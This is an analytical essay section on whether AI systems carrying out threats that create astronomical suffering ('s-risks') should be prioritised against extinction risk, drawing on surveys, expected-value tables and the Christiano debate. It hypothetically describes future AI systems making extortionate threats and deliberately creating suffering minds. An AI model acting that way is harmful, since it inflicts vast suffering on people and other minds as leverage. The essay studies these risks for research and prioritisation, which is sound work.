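The best-known survey, from 2023, involved 2,778 AI researchers. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports the 1,321 answers to one of the survey's questions, about human extinction or "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment". *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) collects other figures, including one from the forecasting site Metaculus and one from the philosopher Toby Ord. *AI Experts on Catastrophe Scenarios*, from If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies, includes a rare answer about suffering.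 Shane Legg, a co-founder of DeepMind, gave it when an interviewer asked him about both extinction and human suffering.

| Who and when | Outcome | Estimate |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Legg, 2011 | Very bad results within a year of roughly human-level AI | "Maybe 5%, maybe 50%" |
| Legg, 2011 | Prolonged human suffering | "Quite unlikely" |
| Ord, 2020 | Existential catastrophe | About 1 in 6, with AI contributing 10 percentage points |
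| AI researchers, 2023 | Extinction or severe disempowerment because of AI | Median 5%, mean 16.2% |
| Metaculus, March 2026 | Extinction or near-extinction by 2100 | 5%, with AI contributing 3 points |
| DiGiovanni, 2023 | The worst s-risks | Much less likely than human extinction |
| Center for Reducing Suffering, undated | Any s-risk | Not negligible, but impossible to calculate precisely |

The definitions differ even when the figures are similar. *The Economics of p(doom)* treats Ord's figure as a probability of extinction, although it also covers futures in which people survive but permanently lose their potential. Legg was asked about human suffering, which excludes the simulated minds that a threatener would probably use. The last two entries cover many causes besides conflict.

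The estimates also depend on who is asked and what they are asked. The researchers' mean is more than three times their median because some gave very high answers. The audience at the Harvard event answered a modified version of the same question before the discussion, and their mean was 50.5%. These people had chosen to attend an event about AI risk, and they answered more than two years after the researchers did. *The Economics of p(doom)* cites a much lower estimate, less than 0.01%, from the AI researcher Yann LeCun. It also cites a 2025 study that found two camps among experts, one seeing AI as a controllable tool and the other as an uncontrollable agent.

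An estimate of extinction risk isn't an upper limit on the risk from AI conflict either. Rival systems could fight over distant galaxies long after 2100, whether or not any people were still alive. In an article for the Center on Long-Term Risk, Althaus and Gloor argue that people often underestimate the chance of vast suffering because they think mainly about extinction and utopia.

DiGiovanni's comparison comes closest to giving a probability for the worst s-risks, but it leaves a very wide range. If the chance of extinction is 5%, an outcome "much less likely" than extinction could have a probability of 0.5% or 0.0005%. Conflict would account for only part of either figure.

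## Could rare events still account for most of the expected harm?

Proponents can accept that AI systems would hardly ever carry out threats to create suffering and still consider the danger important. Suppose that, over the whole future, AI systems carry out a thousand threats, of which 999 cause one unit of harm each and one causes a million. That one threat causes 99.9% of the total harm. The same reasoning applies to an outcome that will probably never happen, if we judge it by its expected disvalue, which is its badness multiplied by its probability.

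### A hundred times less likely but a thousand times worse

Suppose extinction has a probability of 5%, and astronomical suffering from an executed threat has a probability of 0.05%. If the suffering would be 1,000 times as bad as extinction, its expected harm is ten times as great. But this result depends on how much worse the suffering is assumed to be.

| Badness compared with extinction | Expected disvalue compared with extinction | Share of the two combined |
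| --- | --- | --- |
| 10 times | One tenth | 9% |
| 100 times | Equal | 50% |
| 1,000 times | 10 times | 91% |
| 1,000,000 times | 10,000 times | 99.99% |

Astronomical suffering could be less bad than extinction, because extinction would remove all the good that the future could have held. Suppose the future would have been close to ideal, but a threatener uses one ten-thousandth of all resources to create suffering. If those resources can do as much harm as good, and harm and good count equally, the future loses 0.02% of its value, while extinction would remove all of it. For this outcome to be 1,000 times as bad as extinction, each unit of resources would have to do about ten million times as much harm as it could have done good. If the future would have been only a tenth as good as possible, the figure is still about a million.

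One critic of the term "s-risk" objected that it covers both a future in which everyone is tortured all the time and a near-utopia in which one person in 100 billion gets a headache each year, because with enough people, both contain more suffering than Earth has so far. *Venn diagrams of existential, global, and suffering catastrophes* quotes a newer definition, which requires the suffering to be significant relative to expected future suffering. That definition makes it partly true by stipulation that s-risks matter a great deal in expectation, whereas under the original one this has to be shown case by case.

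Someone who cares only about suffering would compare threats that are carried out with other sources of suffering, not with extinction. Suppose there is a 50% chance that future civilisations use a millionth of their resources on simulations that happen to suffer, and a 0.1% chance that a threatener uses a ten-thousandth of all resources to carry out a threat. If both produce the same suffering per unit of resources, threats account for a sixth of the expected total. But a threatener would try to create as much suffering as it could. If it produced ten times as much suffering per unit, threats would account for two thirds.

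### Are s-risks a million times worse than extinction?

In a 2017 online discussion, a reader who had just found an article on s-risks argued that an s-risk outcome could be more than a million times worse than an existential catastrophe such as extinction, without being a million times less likely. The reader asked why everyone shouldn't focus on s-risks.

The AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano replied that he didn't accept the ratio, though he agreed that anyone who did should be concerned mainly with s-risks. He guessed that s-risks were about 100 times less likely, and that the available ways of reducing them were perhaps 10 times less effective. On those numbers, working on s-risks is the better choice only if they are more than 1,000 times as bad. If they are a million times as bad, working on them is 1,000 times better. Christiano also doubted that most of the article's scenarios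 would lead to deliberately maximised suffering, which he thought was the only kind worth worrying about, even for someone who cared only about suffering. Conflict was one of the few scenarios that made sense to him.

The reader defended the ratio by arguing that pain is enough to make a future terrible, whereas a future that people would really value needs much more than pleasure. Christiano answered that there was a good chance, probably above 25%, that good things could be produced as efficiently as bad ones. He cited Shulman's *Are pain and pleasure equally energy-efficient?* (2012), the comparison of pleasure and pain hardware mentioned earlier.

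Even a 25% chance that the best possible universe would be as good as a universe full of pain would be bad greatly affects how the worst outcome compares with extinction. Suppose the universe of pain scores −100 and extinction scores 0, while the best universe has a 25% chance of scoring +100 and otherwise scores almost nothing. Compared with the best universe, extinction then loses 25 points on average and the universe of pain loses 125, which makes the universe of pain five times as bad as extinction. The calculation assumes that survival would otherwise lead to the best universe, and that everyone agrees on the scale.

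Others in the discussion questioned whether good futures are so much harder to produce. One pointed out that the extra ingredients of a good life might be complicated without taking much matter or energy. David Althaus thought that a good future needs many things to go right at once, while any of several failures could produce a dystopia. His argument is a reason to think bad futures are more likely, but it doesn't show that they would be a million times worse.

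Christiano and the reader also disagreed about how far to trust intuitions about suffering. Animals often prefer to keep living even if they might face extreme pain. People who give priority to suffering tend to explain this preference away as a product of evolution. Christiano replied that our horror of intense suffering has a similar origin, so the same argument would undermine it too.

### Why averaging the ratios can mislead

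Christiano's other objection concerned people who are unsure which moral view is right. Suppose someone gives equal probability to a view on which an s-risk outcome is two million times as bad as extinction and a view on which the two outcomes are equally bad.

| | S-risk outcome, if extinction counts as 1 | Extinction, if the s-risk outcome counts as 1 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Suffering-focused view | 2,000,000 | 0.0000005 |
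| Even-handed view | 1 | 1 |
| Average | About 1,000,000 | About 0.5 |

The s-risk outcome appears to be a million times as bad as extinction in the left column, but only twice as bad in the right column. The views and their probabilities are the same in both columns, so the difference comes only from the change of unit.

Christiano's remedy was to average the badness of each outcome first and then compare the two averages, instead of averaging the ratios. But this requires a scale that both views share, and Brian Tomasik argues in Reducing Suffering's *Two envelopes problem for brain size and moral uncertainty* that any choice of scale is arbitrary.

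Tomasik's example is Jim, who has a fairly painless childhood but develops cancer at 23 and suffers for several months before he dies. A traditional utilitarian thinks Jim's life contained ten times as much happiness as suffering, and scores them +10 and −1. A utilitarian who gives suffering more weight thinks the suffering was ten times as important as the happiness, which we can score as +10 and −100, or as +0.1 and −1. If we give the two utilitarian views equal probability, the expected value of Jim's life is −40.5 with the first scoring and about +4 with the second, so whether his life was good overall depends on an arbitrary choice of scale.

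Uncertainty about facts doesn't cause this problem. Someone who has a fixed view of how bad each suffering mind is, but doesn't know how many a threatener could create, can average over the possible numbers. But estimates of how much worse suffering is than extinction usually mix uncertainty about facts with uncertainty about values. Knutsson notes that two people who disagree about trading pleasure against pain in future hardware might disagree about how efficiently the hardware can produce each, or about how much each matters.

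*Solution to the two envelopes problem for moral weights* proposes using experiences we know directly as the common unit. This may work well for comparing the pain of humans and other animals, but it is less decisive here because we know both agony and happiness directly. If the two views in the table agree about how bad agony is, they must disagree about how bad extinction is, so the right column applies and the ratio is two. If they agree about the value of the happiness that extinction would prevent, the left column applies and the ratio is a million.

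Tomasik prefers to imagine a parliament in which each moral view has a faction and the factions bargain over how to divide his resources. Someone who gave the two views equal weight might then spend half their effort on s-risks and half on preventing extinction, whatever scale they used.

### What executed threats would cost on different moral views

In *Convergence and Compromise*, Fin Moorhouse and William MacAskill of Forethought use a simple example to show how much depends on the weight given to bads. Suppose executed threats take up 1% of all resources. If goods and bads weigh equally, even the worst threats lower the value of the future by only two percentage points, one for the good those resources would have done and one for the harm they do instead. But if bads weigh 100 times as much, the remaining 99% of resources produce 99 units of good against 100 units of bad, so the future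 has negative value overall.

Moral views also differ in how they add up goods and bads. On an unbounded view, more resources can always make the future better, while on a view that is bounded above, there is a limit to how good the future can get. A bounded view can add goods and bads together and apply the limit to the total, or it can score them separately and then add the scores.

Suppose that, on some view, value reaches its upper limit at 50 units of good, and goods and bads weigh equally. In the example above, joint scoring gives 99 − 1 = 98 units, well above the limit, so the threats don't lower the future's score. With separate scoring, the goods earn the maximum score, but the bads still lower the total, and extra happiness can't make up for them.

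The table shows whether Moorhouse and MacAskill think trade between groups with different values would still lead to a "mostly-great" future, one that achieves most of the value it could have had. They assume that carrying out threats uses a small but meaningful share of resources.

| Type of view | Would the future be mostly great? |
| --- | --- |
| Bounded above, joint scoring, bads not much weightier than goods | Likely |
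| Bounded above, joint scoring, bads much weightier | Unlikely |
| Bounded above, separate scoring, with a lower limit at least as large as the upper one | Unlikely, with a net value of zero at best |
| Bounded above, separate scoring, with no lower limit or a far larger one | Unlikely, and probably worse than nothing |
| Unbounded above, bads not much weightier | Uncertain |
| Unbounded above, bads much weightier | Unlikely |

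The third row has a zero because a rich civilisation would probably reach both limits, and they would cancel. The fifth is marked "uncertain" mainly because groups that always want more resources have less to gain from trading with each other, so the group with the best values might end up with only a small part of the future. Threats contribute little to that uncertainty.

These conclusions depend on what counts as a meaningful share. On an unbounded view, if one ten-thousandth of all resources went to threats and bads weighed 100 times as much as goods, an otherwise ideal future would lose about 1% of its value. Bads would have to weigh about 10,000 times as much as goods to cancel the good. The exception is the view that scores goods and bads separately, because a tiny share of cosmic resources might be enough to reach its lower limit.

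The verdicts also assume that the threats happen. Suppose there is a 0.1% chance that executed threats use 1% of all resources, and bads weigh 100 times as much as goods. The expected loss is then about 0.1 percentage points. If the future would otherwise be ideal, a 5% chance of extinction is an expected loss of 5 points, which is 50 times as large.

Extinction would be a much smaller loss if the future would probably fall far short of ideal. *Will morally motivated actors steer us towards a near-best future?*, MacAskill's summary of the Forethought essay, gives his best guess that, if humanity survives, the expected value of the future is 5–10% of the best achievable. The same 5% chance of extinction then means an expected loss of only 0.25 to 0.5 points, while the expected loss from threats stays at about 0.1. So the more pessimistic we are about how good the future will be, the more threats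 matter relative to extinction, even if they become no more likely. MacAskill calls it "a big caveat" that his estimate leaves out s-risks.

Moorhouse and MacAskill say they have "not particularly dug into this issue, despite its importance". They note that there is little public writing on threats, partly because people worry that spreading knowledge about threats could make them more common. They also find it unclear whether groups with different values could agree on a stable legal system that reliably prevented destructive threats. Existing laws forbid many kinds of extortion, but not every threat that would destroy value.

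They still recommend trying hard to prevent such threats, even if this requires some sacrifice, because most of the moral views they consider are sensitive to them. Their analysis is good evidence that carrying out threats could matter on many views, but they do not estimate how many resources such threats would use.

### Tiny probabilities of vast harm

Comparing options by expected harm can lead to strange conclusions when the stakes have no limit. Suppose you can either save a million people from agony for certain or take a one in 10²⁰ chance of saving 10³⁰. The gamble saves ten billion people on average, so it counts as 10,000 times better, even though it will almost certainly save no one. Philosophers call a theory fanatical if it lets any chance of a large enough prize or disaster, however small the chance, outweigh a near-certainty.

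Pascal's mugging, the far-fetched threat described earlier, exploits this kind of reasoning. The stranger can always name enough victims to outweigh the threat's improbability. An agent that reasons this way about s-risks would be an easy target for the kind of threats it is trying to prevent.

With Armstrong's floor on its utility function, an agent would refuse to pay the mugger, but it would also ignore any suffering beyond the floor. Another reply is that far-fetched possibilities cancel out. *Uncommon Utilitarianism #3* makes a related point about Pascal's wager, the argument that even a small chance of infinite reward is a reason to believe in God. For every action, one can imagine a god who rewards it infinitely, so the argument supports every action equally. Similarly, the possibility that a stranger might punish you for paying offsets the possibility that one might punish you for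 refusing, unless you have reason to think one is more likely.

There are particular reasons to expect threats between AI systems, such as incompatible commitments, so these threats aren't arbitrary in this way, and they needn't be especially improbable. *Extinction risk and longtermism* defends concern about extinction similarly, arguing that one could reasonably assign a probability of 5% or 10% to something securing humanity's long-term survival, so the case doesn't rest on tiny probabilities. In the earlier illustration, where each step in the chain had a probability of 0.3, the total probability was 0.07%, which is low, but people take precautions against less likely dangers.

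A sceptic can answer that the probability of making a difference is what matters. If a research programme would prevent one in a thousand of the disasters in that illustration, its chance of preventing one is about one in 1.4 million. This is far higher than a mugger's one in 10¹², but small enough that people might reasonably disagree about whether to act on it.

Rare outcomes can also be extremely good. *Questioning the value of extinction risk reduction* summarises an argument that the expected value of survival depends mainly on the best and worst possible futures, and that very good futures are more likely than very bad ones because more agents will try to create good things than bad things. Threats are a partial exception, since an agent that makes threats may create suffering as efficiently as it can without wanting suffering for its own sake. The paper also describes a contributor's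 view that some amounts of suffering may be too great for any amount of happiness to justify. On that view, no finite ratio can express how much worse such suffering is than happiness is good, and even a very small risk of it could outweigh a much larger chance of a wonderful future.

### Estimates that could be wrong by a factor of a hundred

The calculation at the start of this discussion gave executed threats ten times the expected disvalue of extinction. If their probability is 100 times lower than assumed, their expected disvalue is only a tenth of extinction's. The result would be the same if the calculation overstated their badness relative to extinction by a factor of 100. Nobody can test either estimate.

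Proponents can reply that uncertainty about a probability doesn't justify treating it as zero. Suppose someone thinks the chance of astronomical suffering is equally likely to be 0.1% or 0.0001%. The average is about 0.05%, half of the higher figure, even though the lower figure is 1,000 times smaller. Averaging is legitimate here because the uncertainty is about facts.

But almost all of the result then comes from the more pessimistic estimate. If that estimate was a guess, 0.05% looks more precise than it is. Someone who compares many speculative disasters this way will also tend to pick the one whose danger they have overestimated most. A sensible response is to treat high expected harm as a reason to investigate, and to require better evidence before giving up much to prevent the disaster.

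### Priority depends on what anyone can do

The priority a danger deserves also depends on how much working on it would help. Christiano thought the best direct way to reduce s-risks was to make civilisation less vulnerable to extortion. He considered this less urgent than alignment because people could return to it later, unless alignment failed and civilisation committed itself to a mistaken way of making decisions.

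It may also be hard to tell whether an intervention helps. Suppose a project has a 55% chance of preventing some suffering and a 45% chance of causing the same amount. Its expected benefit is only a tenth of what it would be if success were certain. This is a real concern for work on threats, because more credible commitments can prevent some conflicts and worsen others. In *Why does any particular AI safety work reduce s-risks more*, one contributor argues that long-term effects are so hard to foresee that the best option, even for people focused on suffering, is to work towards a period of careful reflection before civilisation makes irreversible choices.

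Some steps avoid much of this problem because they require few resources and seem unlikely to backfire. Two discussed earlier are avoiding training that rewards spite and keeping safe Pareto improvements possible. Even if s-risk work were generally one-tenth as effective as alignment work, a few such steps could still be worth taking.

The sceptic can therefore be right that conflict would rarely cause astronomical suffering, and proponents can still be right to prioritise the risk. The reader who began the 2017 discussion admitted they had always known that s-risks were less likely than extinction, but had wrongly concluded that there was no need to worry about them. It would be just as hasty to conclude that s-risks should take priority over everything else because their scale is enormous.

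Christiano thought that studying s-risks looked much better than any direct intervention known at the time, and that it was probably worth some resources even for people who don't give suffering special weight. He suggested a compromise in which everyone would spend a little time on s-risks and take the easiest opportunities to reduce them, while people focused on suffering would do fewer things that made the destruction of the world more likely. Kaj Sotala replied that he supported the compromise.
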